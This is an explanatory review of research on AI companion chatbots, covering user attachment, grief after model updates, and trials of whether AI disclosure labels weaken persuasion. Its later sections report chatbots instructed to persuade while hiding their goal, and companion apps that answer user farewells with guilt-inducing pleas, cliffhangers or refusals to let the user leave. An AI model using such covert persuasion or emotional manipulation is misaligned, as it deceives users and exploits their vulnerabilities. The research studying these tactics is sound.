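The trial began with 2,028 UK adults, who each talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half were randomly assigned to discuss their emotional lives, and the other half to debate government policy. The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

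| What people rated | Difference in points (seeking minus avoiding) |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could easily be chance) |
| Feeling connected to it and understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
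| How conscious AI assistants seem | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI assistants really are conscious and have feelings | +4.9 |

The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by these versions. Yet their sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased, slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern from research on addiction, in which people go on wanting something they like less and less. About 23% of participants fitted the pattern, although the main analysis counted even a tiny change in each direction.

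Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. They were also about to lose a paid daily task that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. Losing the task could explain why sadness rose with every version of the chatbot, but not why people were sadder to stop talking to the friendlier versions, since the pay ended for everyone.

At the end, the researchers announced that they would shut down the servers and let participants either finish at once or say goodbye to the chatbot first, for no extra pay. About 44% said goodbye. Participants' odds of doing so were about twice those of 1,506 other people who had talked to the chatbot only once, so ordinary politeness probably doesn't explain all the goodbyes. However, the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to one conversation or a month of them, and participants weren't reliably more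 likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions than to the relationship-avoiding ones.

These bonds brought no measurable benefit. After a month, people who had talked to a relationship-seeking version of the AI were no less lonely, anxious or depressed than those who had talked to a relationship-avoiding one.

### Three weeks of Replika or word games

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, it found no difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or how people thought their daily task affected their relationships. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more.

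When the researchers followed up four weeks later, 65 people in each group replied. Of these, 40 had continued with the word games and 14 (22%) with Replika. Wordle is a demanding comparison, but if three weeks of daily conversation usually produced a strong bond, more people would presumably have continued with Replika.

Earlier trials that Guingrich and Graziano review also had mixed results. In one, 118 people talked to an older chatbot called Mitsuku seven times in three weeks, liked it less over time, and did not come to see it as a friend. In another, people who discussed personal matters with ChatGPT or a similar chatbot for five weeks became more attached to it, though not more dependent on it.

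Most volunteers in such trials had not gone looking for a companion. People who download one because they are lonely or curious may bond with it much more easily, so the trials probably underestimate how often regular users become attached. Studies that recruit only devoted users probably overestimate it.

### When a company changes the companion

In February 2023, Replika abruptly stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play, after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Some adult subscribers felt that a partner had rejected them. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT with GPT-5, which many users found colder.

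Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

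Some of these people may simply have been angry that a product they paid for had got worse. To separate grief from disappointment, the team asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion and losing other things, such as a favourite app, a car or a pet. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), users expected to be about as disappointed over the companion as over the other things. But they expected to mourn it more than any other technology, and to mourn only a pet more. These were predictions, and people may be poor at predicting how long they would grieve. Still, users answered differently about mourning and disappointment, which suggests that they were not just complaining about bad service.

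Grief over an update is especially useful evidence about whether knowing protects people, because few events make it plainer that a companion is a company's software. The users in these posts still felt they had lost something, and many longed for the old version. But people who deleted the app without being upset had little reason to post about it. De Freitas acknowledges that Reddit users are a self-selecting group, and that words such as "depressed" in a post are not a diagnosis.

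*“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) also says that users report grief comparable to losing a human being, and that no platform has deliberately designed a way for these relationships to end. The review *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* includes a study that followed 25 Replika users, in which updates and glitches destroyed trust and led people to abandon the relationship. So a bond strong enough to cause grief can still break when the software stops behaving like the same character.

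### What people in AI relationships say

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen had argued with their companion. Seven had broken up with it, and five of those had gone back.

One man said it felt "really bad" when his companion's remarks made him suddenly realise, halfway through a chat, that she was an AI. He must have already known this but no longer had it in mind. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warned that such reminders might hurt people. A woman confessed her love to a companion on the Chinese model DeepSeek, which kept replying that she should love someone in the real world. She persisted for three or four days, until the chatbot agreed to be her partner.

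For other participants, thinking about what the companion was did weaken the relationship. One woman could discuss films with her Replika, but it bothered her that the companion was only searching the web for things to say: "She wasn't seeing it. She wasn't experiencing it." She downgraded the romance to a friendship and then ended it. Another woman stopped talking to her companion while she wondered whether he liked her or was just programmed to act like it. Within days she missed him and went back. She compared being without him to coming off drugs.

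Both women knew from the start that they were dating software, but that knowledge affected them later, when they wanted something software could not give. A rating taken in the first week would not have shown this effect. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) describes a similar tension among students, who willingly tell an AI personal things while recognising its limits as a partner.

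Some participants were less sure that their companion was artificial. One man said that when he was depressed, he started thinking that his companion was a real person. Another was cycling home in tears one night when he thought he heard something behind him, and he stopped to look around in case his companion had come into the real world to find him. Four of the 16 had wondered about or firmly believed in the possibility of one day sharing a world with their companion, in this life or after death. The study is far too small to show how common this is, but it suggests that someone who knows at first that a companion is artificial may be less sure a year later.

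### Is it attachment?

Psychologists use "attachment" for something more specific than fondness or frequent use. In attachment theory, which began as an account of infants and their caregivers, the four markers of attachment are: seeking closeness, feeling distress at separation, finding comfort in the other person when distressed (a safe haven), and getting enough security from the bond to go out and explore the world (a secure base).

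De Freitas argues that all four markers of attachment appear in people's use of AI companions. A review led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo is more sceptical. It examined 12 studies of chatbots and robots and found that the studies fall short of showing true attachment, according to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026). Both sides use essentially the same four markers, so they mainly disagree about what counts as evidence for them.

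| Marker | Evidence that De Freitas cites | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Staying close | Replika users chat daily and feel closer to the companion than to anyone except a family member | People can use something often and like it without being attached to it |
| Distress at separation | Users grieved after updates, and they expect to mourn a lost companion | The posts come from a self-selecting group, and the mourning is only predicted |
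| Safe haven | A companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger | A stranger can provide relief without being an attachment figure |
| Secure base | Students who used a wellness companion for six weeks felt more connected to their university | Other kinds of support might have done the same |

De Freitas accepts that, of the four markers, the secure base has the weakest evidence. A bigger problem is that the evidence for the four markers comes from different people using different apps, so the users who mourn a companion may not be the ones who gained confidence from it. The strongest evidence would come from following the same users for months and finding all four markers in each user's relationship with one companion.

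The sceptical review has weaknesses too. Its 12 studies are not a complete set, and the team had to reconstruct its selection because the records of the original database search no longer exist. The review concludes only that researchers have not yet demonstrated attachment, so many users could still be attached.

Other work uses "attachment" more loosely. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) defines the bond as one-way, from user to AI. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* mentions a definition of AI addiction as excessive attachment to AI systems and difficulty in stopping. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the grief and anger over Replika's change to withdrawal, which would make the users more like people deprived of a drug than people who have lost a partner. The woman who went back to her companion described both, saying that she missed having someone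 to share good food with and that it felt like taking drugs.

Whether a user's bond meets all four criteria matters more to a clinician deciding how to help the user than to researchers measuring whether knowing that an AI is artificial protects people. Researchers can compare how much two groups miss a companion without agreeing on what to call the feeling.

### The missing comparison group

The grief and the romances show that people can form strong bonds with a companion they know is software. They can't show whether knowing this weakens the bond, because the studies had no comparable group of users who didn't know they were using an AI.

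Suppose that, after a month, users who know their companion is an AI rate their sadness at losing it at 45 out of 100. If otherwise similar people who believed it was human would have averaged 80, knowing prevents almost half of the sadness, but if they would have averaged 47, it prevents hardly any. Kirk and colleagues' results are compatible with either case, because their relationship-avoiding versions changed how the chatbot behaved but not whether people knew it was an AI.

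Interviews with people in AI relationships also leave out the people whom knowing that the AI is artificial protected most. Chen and Hiniker recruited only people who had had an AI romance, which excluded anyone who tried a companion, thought "this is just a program" and deleted it.

The closest thing to a long-term comparison is a trial De Freitas describes, in which people texted daily with either an AI companion or a randomly assigned human peer. The companion reduced loneliness less than the peer did. This is consistent with the idea that knowing the companion is artificial weakens the benefit, but the peers also wrote different messages and had briefly met the participants in person.

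Researchers have misled people about a chatbot for a few minutes at a time, but it would be hard to justify letting someone confide for months in a chatbot they believed was human. A more honest study would have people exchange messages with a pen friend for a month. The researchers would tell one group that their partner was an AI. They would tell the other group, truthfully, that half of the group's partners were AIs and half were people, and that they would find out which they had at the end. The researchers would then compare attachment between the two groups, including only people who had an AI partner. The difference would understate the full effect of knowing, because the second group would be unsure rather than mistaken, but a large difference would be strong evidence that knowledge limits attachment.

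### Do people who see more of a mind bond more strongly?

Without such a trial, researchers can look for weaker evidence by comparing users who all know that a companion is an AI but differ in how much of a mind they think it has. If those who attribute more mind to it also bond more strongly with it, the degree of belief may affect the strength of the bond, and users who are sure it has no mind may be partly protected.

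Guingrich and Graziano found a link of this kind. They measured anthropomorphism by asking how far people thought Replika could feel, plan and be conscious, and how humanlike it was. People who scored higher also said that Replika had a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends, usually a good one (the correlation was 0.52 for the size of the effect). They tended to be people who had wanted company more on the first day. A statistical model multiplies the two links to estimate how much of the connection between wanting company and feeling an effect runs through anthropomorphism:

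0.54 (wanting company → anthropomorphism) × 0.30 (anthropomorphism → effect) ≈ 0.16

The whole connection was 0.29, so more than half of it ran through anthropomorphism.

The results from the word-game group are a reason for caution. Some players attributed a bit of mind even to the games, and those who did so more also reported that the games affected their relationships more. The link between anthropomorphism and reported effect was 0.31 in this group, almost the same as for Replika. Seeing a mind in a word game seems unlikely to change how people get on with their families, so some people may just give higher answers to all such questions. Anthropomorphism also had no detectable link to scores on a separate scale of social health. And the study measured reported effects on human relationships, not people's bonds with the chatbot.

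More direct evidence comes from the five-week trial of ChatGPT and similar chatbots, in which people who saw the AI as more humanlike were moderately more attached to it. Dolan describes another study in which people who worry about rejection reported more problematic chatbot use, particularly if they tended to see the AI as humanlike. Neither finding shows that seeing the AI as humanlike strengthened the bond, since people may also come to see it that way because they are fond of it.

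Only Banks and Li randomly varied what people read about a companion's mind. People who read that the companion, Jackie, had a mind were slightly less doubtful about feeling in step with it. Participants who already thought that AI could feel were more likely to see Jackie as a partner they could be in step with, while those who already thought that AI could reason and plan were more likely to think Jackie could inspire or better them. The experiment had only 46 participants, and a 15-minute chat can show first impressions but not bonds. The descriptions also barely changed how people classified Jackie afterwards, so a firmer change of belief might have had a larger effect.

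Kirk and colleagues found that relationship-seeking chatbots increased both attachment and the belief that AI is conscious. The belief may have strengthened the attachment, or the chatbots' friendly behaviour may have caused both separately. Memory of earlier conversations also made AI seem more conscious, by 4.5 points, but had little effect on most other outcomes, which is slight evidence against a strong role for belief.

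People's feelings probably have some influence on what they believe about a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano measured people's wish for company before telling them they would use a chatbot, so seeing a mind in Replika cannot have caused that wish. Loneliness did not predict anthropomorphism, perhaps because some lonely people have stopped looking for company.

At the end of the month-long trial, most people still believed that AI is not truly conscious, but those who had talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot were less sure. A single conversation produced no detectable change in this belief, but the researchers questioned that group a month later, when a brief effect could have faded. If believing that AI is not conscious weakens attachment, a month with such a chatbot may reduce that protection even if users never forget that it is an AI.

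## Whether disclosure weakens persuasion

A chatbot can change someone's opinion in a few minutes, whereas attachment takes weeks or months to form. Researchers can therefore study persuasion using comparison groups, which most studies of attachment lack. In the most careful trial so far, telling people they were talking to an AI did not change how much it persuaded them, but also telling them what it had been instructed to do halved its persuasive effect.

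### One chatbot and three notices

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran this trial in July 2026 with 1,500 adults in the UK. Each participant rated one of 60 policies, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated it again. The researchers chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had changed minds fairly easily. They presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign and instructed the chatbot to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, without revealing that it was trying to persuade.

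The chatbot had the same instructions for everyone, and only the notice differed. About a third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card stating that their partner was an AI chatbot and not a person, with the European Union's "AI generated" badge, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires this kind of identity disclosure. The rest saw the same card with an intent disclosure added, which named the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and stated that they included hiding its goal.

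| | No notice | AI label | AI label and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the chatbot's position (points out of 100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0 to 100) | 63 | 64 | 59 |
| "My conversation partner tried to manipulate me" (1 to 7) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Looked for flaws and argued back in their heads (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
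| Aware that someone was trying to persuade them (1 to 7) | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

(The ratings of warmth, manipulation, arguing back and awareness are estimates for someone who started out neutral about the policy.)

People who saw the intent disclosure argued back more, both in their heads and in the chat, and wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. They also judged the campaign more harshly and supported stronger penalties for it, but they didn't get noticeably angrier.

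The reaction was strikingly mild. These people had read that the chatbot had been told to change their opinion and to conceal this, yet their average answer on manipulation was below the midpoint of the scale, and they still felt more warm than cold towards it.

### How to show that a label does nothing

Green and Brock's experiments on fiction labels were too small to show that a label does nothing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr checked this directly with an equivalence test, which works like this:

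1. Before collecting any data, the researchers choose a difference that they would consider too small to matter. Here it was 3.7 points in either direction.
2. They then estimate the difference and its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. After adjusting for people's initial opinions, the label group had moved 0.06 points more than the group with no notice, with a standard error of 1.23.
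3. They work out the range of differences that fit the data: 0.06 ± 1.645 × 1.23, or about −2.0 to 2.1.
4. If the whole range lies between −3.7 and 3.7, they conclude that the groups are equivalent for practical purposes.

The multiplier 1.645 gives a 90% range. Researchers use this instead of the usual 95% because they run two tests, each with a 5% chance of error. One tests whether the label could have lowered persuasion by 3.7 points or more, and the other tests whether it could have raised it by that much.

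With a sixteenth as many participants, the study's standard error would have been four times as large. The same estimate would still have shown no significant difference, but its range would have run from about −8 to 8. Those data would have been consistent with a label that removed most of the chatbot's 12.6-point effect.

The bound of 3.7 points was rather wide, since a label could prevent more than a quarter of the persuasion and still fall within it. But the range the researchers found is narrower and suggests that the label removed at most about a sixth. Warmth and perceived manipulation were also statistically equivalent with and without the label.

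### Almost everyone already knew

These results don't show that knowing a chatbot is artificial has no effect on persuasion, because for almost everyone the AI label was only a reminder. Among the people who saw no label, 98% knew the chatbot was artificial anyway, and nearly 30% mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

Even if learning the truth had made the other 2% immune to the chatbot, the average shift would have fallen by only a quarter of a point. Of the people who saw the label, 98% recalled it afterwards, so few of them had overlooked it.

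This is still useful to a legislator, because most users of AI companions also know that they are talking to an AI. It is good evidence that reminding people of this does little to make them more critical of an argument about policy. To find out whether the knowledge itself matters, researchers need some participants who think that a human is arguing with them.

### Arguments attributed to a human

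Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An AI had written all the messages, but the researchers told some readers that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told a third group nothing about the author. In the third group, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure, so a label could give people new information. The labels did change what readers believed about the author, and 92% of those who saw one accepted it.

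The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. Readers who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. They moved no less than readers who saw no label. Gallegos and colleagues did not run an equivalence test, but their figures imply a 90% range of about −2.6 to 0.5 points for the difference between the AI and human labels. Knowing that an AI wrote the message might therefore remove up to a quarter of its effect, but probably not half. Among readers who believed their label, the difference was 1.82 points and close to statistical significance. Both labels described the author as an expert, so a plain "written by AI" label might have weakened the message more.

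In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. A chatbot then argued against it with evidence in a live conversation. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs. The drop did not differ significantly between the two groups.

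Boissin and colleagues supported this with a Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are under two statistical models. The data were about 518,000 times more probable under a model that ignored both the description and the chatbot's style than under one that included them. But the simpler model leaves out six terms. If each contributed equally, the factor for each would be about nine (9⁶ is roughly 531,000), which is only moderate evidence for leaving that term out.

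It is also unclear how many people in the "expert" group thought they were talking to a human, because the researchers never explicitly told them they were. In their comments afterwards, 45% clearly referred to a human and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

### A trial in which the human label mattered

A newer experiment found the opposite. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot debate a COVID conspiracy theory with people who had negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. The researchers expected participants to be more open with an AI, since it seems neutral and can't look down on anyone. Instead, confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they believed they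 were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. On these figures, knowing it was an AI removed nearly half of the effect.

The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so the roughly 180 left in that group may have been the most gullible. That would explain the whole difference only if the debate had made the excluded people about 5 points *more* confident in the theory. Anger at being tricked could have done this, but it seems unlikely, since people who only chatted about the fire department became just 0.8 points more confident.

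Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about who is speaking when the subject is their own health, and that the public has become warier of chatbots. They found that participants considered the AI less neutral than the supposed human, which may explain part of the gap. If personal relevance is the reason, this trial may be a better guide to AI companions than the trials about student athletes, because companion users talk mostly about their own lives. But it is only one trial, and Boissin and colleagues found no difference using much the same method.

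The protection was also bad for people in this case, because the chatbot was arguing against a conspiracy theory and those who knew it was an AI kept more of their false belief.

### Why purpose adds something that source does not

The usual explanation for the intent disclosure's success is persuasion knowledge. The marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994 that people who recognise a persuasion attempt and its tactics treat the message differently. They look for what is missing and wonder why the speaker chose these points. Learning only that the speaker is an AI does not necessarily prompt this scrutiny, because an AI could equally be giving a balanced summary.

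A speaker's purpose matters even to a perfectly rational listener. Suppose there are ten relevant facts about a policy, and you want to know whether eight of them favour it or only five. A speaker tells you three facts, all favourable.

If an impartial speaker picked the three at random, the chance of this is 47% when eight facts are favourable and 8% when five are:

(8 × 7 × 6) ÷ (10 × 9 × 8) ≈ 0.47

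(5 × 4 × 3) ÷ (10 × 9 × 8) ≈ 0.08

Three favourable facts from an impartial speaker would be good evidence that a policy has a strong case. A speaker instructed to argue for the policy would give you three favourable facts either way, so you could infer nothing from their all being favourable, but you would still learn the facts. This may be why half of the chatbot's effect remained when people were told its intent. They gave less weight to the facts all being favourable, but some of the facts still influenced them.

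Knowing the source does help when it bears on whether the content is true. According to *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced people's belief in the images' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments. A photograph of a flood is no longer evidence of a flood if an AI generated it, but an argument for paying student athletes is equally sound whoever wrote it.

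The evidence for persuasion knowledge as the mechanism is suggestive at best. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial, awareness of being persuaded rose more clearly than anything else they measured. But people answered those questions after giving their final opinion of the policy, so someone who had not changed her mind might have inferred that she had been arguing back. Even people who saw no notice tended to agree that the chatbot was trying to influence them, so for many people the disclosure only confirmed a suspicion.

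A card had warned people that the chatbot would try to change their minds, so some may also have been reluctant to admit that it had. That would make the disclosure look more protective than it was.

### Which part of the disclosure worked?

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used one card to tell people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them of a particular position, how it would do so, and that it had been instructed to hide this. Their trial therefore cannot separate the effects of these three disclosures.

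Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, suggest that people may not need details about the particular chatbot. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, they tested a short general warning that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may present information selectively, without saying that this chatbot was doing so. A second version also stated the position the chatbot would argue for. Together, the warnings reduced persuasion by 48%, almost exactly as much as the full disclosure in the UK. In the experiment that compared them, the general warning reduced the shift in views by 3.2 points and the specific one by 3.5, though both estimates were imprecise.

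If a general warning works as well as a specific one, a company could protect users without revealing its instructions to the chatbot, and the warning would not depend on the company being honest about its aims. But a general warning applies equally to a chatbot that is telling the truth. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT corrected misconceptions about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Telling people that the model was biased against their party reduced the effect of the correction by 28%. People who were told this wrote more and argued more, as the British participants did, but they were mostly resisting the view that economists hold.

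Disclosing the purpose doesn't always work, either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly designated a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and asked people to choose a book. Among people using an ordinary search engine, 22% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61% of those using a chatbot instructed to push those books. When the researchers warned people in advance and put a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book, the share was still 55.5%, and the drop could easily be due to chance. They tested the two versions of the chatbot a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison less reliable.

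The warning may have done so little here for several reasons. Someone choosing between unfamiliar novels has no opinion to defend and few counterarguments, whereas most people can think of an argument against a tax. The label also identified which books the chatbot was promoting, but not how it was promoting them. Salvi and colleagues found that people were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had attached caveats to the others or described them flatly, and a label on the sponsored book does not draw attention to these tactics. Some chatbots presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. The chatbot in the UK trial could not counter the disclosure in this way because it had no information about which notice people had seen.

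### One short conversation

In the UK trial, people read a striking card, had to wait at least ten seconds before continuing, and then talked for a few minutes. Someone who saw the same card every day might stop reading it, as people do with cookie notices. Even in this one session, only 79% of those who saw the intent disclosure recalled it correctly. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure lowered persuasion by 8.6 points among people who took it in, and by about 6.8 points among everyone who saw it. If recall fell further with repetition, the protection would presumably weaken too.

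The choice of policies also made the chatbot look more persuasive than it is. In everyday use, a chatbot rarely has an opportunity to argue for a position. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans an AI assistant for four weeks to get them used to it. For the next eight weeks, some had a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. It moved their opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, whereas a single openly persuasive chat moved other participants' opinions by 0.36.

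The open chat worked about ten times as well even though people could tell it was trying to persuade them. They rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher on this than other people rated a chat on a neutral topic. So people can recognise persuasion as it happens and still change their minds, at least when the arguments are long and full of information.

### When the persuader is a friend

None of these trials used a companion as the persuader, and no other published trial seems to have done so. The assistant in the eight-week experiment was familiar to participants, but they used it for tasks like planning trips, and nothing suggests that they were fond of it. The opinions of participants who had trusted it more beforehand moved somewhat further (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021), but this difference could easily be due to chance. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025)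 did use a companion-style chatbot, but it tested messages meant to stop people from leaving, not arguments meant to change their opinions.

This gap matters because the chatbots in the persuasion trials persuaded people mainly with evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) links larger drops in conspiracy beliefs to factual argument, not to rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. A fact can persuade people whoever presents it, so an AI label takes away little of its force. When a user follows a companion's advice because it has been kind to her, the effect of the advice depends much more on what she thinks of the companion. The AI label left warmth unchanged in the UK trial, where everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, but lowered closeness in the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, where participants otherwise believed their partner was human.

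An intent disclosure could therefore work better against a companion, because learning that the kindness had a purpose might weaken its effect. It could also work worse, because someone who has confided in a companion for a year may not believe the notice or may feel that it applies to other people's chatbots. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card made the chatbot seem 5 points colder to people who had no prior relationship with it.

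Researchers could test whether affection weakens the effect of disclosure by combining two existing designs. In their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues gave people chatbots that were either friendly or distant. After a similar month, each chatbot could argue for a policy, with half of the users first being told that its purpose is to persuade them. If the disclosure halved the distant chatbot's persuasive effect but barely reduced the friendly one's, that would be evidence that affection can override knowledge of a persuader's purpose. Later studies would need to test personal advice, because companion users are more likely to ask questions such as whether to forgive a sister, and they can't look up the facts that the companion leaves out.

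## Manipulation of informed users, and the feeling of being immune

A user can check the claims in a chatbot's argument for a policy, but a plea not to log off gives her much less to check. Several popular companion apps produce such pleas, even though their users generally know they are talking to software.

Open persuasion offers reasons, while manipulation hides its purpose or exploits a weakness. The same words can do either. A friend who truthfully says "Please don't leave, I need you" may give you a good reason to stay, but the same sentence from a program that needs nobody is a reason only to someone who believes it. A user who knows she is talking to a program should therefore find this plea fairly easy to resist.

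Julian De Freitas and two co-authors tested such pleas in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They count a reply as manipulative if, after the user says she is leaving, it plays on a particular emotion and tries to override her decision by exploiting an emotional vulnerability. They judged replies by their wording, so a reply could count even if nobody at the company had planned it.

### What companions write when a user says goodbye

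Users said goodbye to chatbots in between 11% and 23% of conversations across the three sets the researchers examined, although the share passed half among some of the longest conversations. A farewell is useful to a company that earns money from engagement because it shows that the user is about to leave while there is still time to respond.

De Freitas and colleagues collected 1,200 replies that AI companions gave to farewells, 200 from each of six apps. No user wrote the farewells, although the researchers describe them as real. The language model GPT-4o posed as a person and exchanged four rounds of messages with a companion, and the researchers then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers sorted the replies and agreed on nearly all of them.

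They judged 59% of the replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The widely quoted 37% is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%.

The commonest tactic, in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that her departure would hurt the companion (21%), pressed her with questions (20%) or hinted at something she would miss, such as a selfie (16%). In 13% the companion acted as though she could not leave without its permission, and in 3% it ignored the farewell. (The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined two tactics.)

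The count can be disputed. Many friends say "You're leaving already?" and few people would call that manipulation. On three of the apps the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a character written to be jealous may grab users by the arm because its fans enjoy it. De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether such replies come from developers' instructions, training or a side effect of training. But Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave, and the other apps produced these replies even to new users.

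### How long people stayed

In the main experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie. The researchers then had them send a farewell and randomly assigned each person one of six replies. After reading it, participants could stop or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. They learned only afterwards that the extra minutes earned extra pay, so they had no financial reason to stay.

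| Jessie's reply | Time stayed (seconds) | Messages sent | Readers' intention to give up the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

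(The last column comes from a later study of different people, whose neutral reply was "Okay. That's all for now".)

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly goodbye. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* reports an increase of up to 14-fold, which must refer to the number of messages, since time rose about sixfold at most. The strongest reply added 82 seconds, which is not much for one evening, but a companion can use the same tactic every night. Because the researchers had told these people to say goodbye, it is less clear than the paper implies that they wanted to leave.

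"I need you", which makes sense only if Jessie has needs, added the least time. "One more thing" added the most, and people can be curious about the next message whether a human or a machine is sending it. We would expect this pattern if knowing that Jessie was software protected people from appeals to its feelings but not from a cliffhanger. The experiment can't confirm this, because it had no group that believed Jessie was human. The "I need you" reply also said "I exist solely for you", and people would probably also be quick to leave a human stranger who said that after 15 minutes.

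A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the "one more thing" reply, which worked about as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. So the cliffhanger can work on people who have not formed a bond with the AI. The plea might well work only on people who have, but nobody has tested it on people who have had the same companion for a year.

### Curiosity, anger and politeness

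Jessie's reply would be harder to call manipulative if people stayed because it made the conversation more fun. In the second experiment, people's expected enjoyment of continuing was around 57 out of 100 with or without the cliffhanger, but their curiosity was 68 with it and about 51 without it.

In the first experiment, curiosity helped to explain why people stayed for "one more thing". People who reported more anger sent more messages and words after every manipulative reply but did not stay longer, which may mean that they complained quickly and left. Guilt explained none of the effects. This analysis is weaker than the comparison of how long people stayed, because people rated their feelings after the conversation. Someone who had just quarrelled with Jessie may have remembered more anger than they felt when the reply arrived.

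The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had answered the manipulative reply at least once. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One told Jessie, "You have been more than enough". Another wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The second person used the knowledge that Jessie is a program to dismiss the plea. The first presumably knew this too and was kind anyway, perhaps because being kind takes so little effort.

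### Which tactics did people recognise?

In another study, 1,137 people read a single exchange between a user and an AI companion from an invented company. They rated all five of the replies tested as more manipulative than a neutral one. Three of the replies also made people more inclined to give up the app and warn others about it: one that pressed the user for an answer, one that sounded needy, and one in which the companion described grabbing the user's arm. The reply "You're leaving already?" made them somewhat more likely to hold the company liable, while "one more thing" did the company no measurable harm.

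De Freitas and colleagues conclude that subtle tactics may prolong use "without detection". But their ratings suggest that people recognise the cliffhanger as manipulative when a researcher asks about it, and don't hold it against the company. Users who mind so little have no particular reason to guard against it next time.

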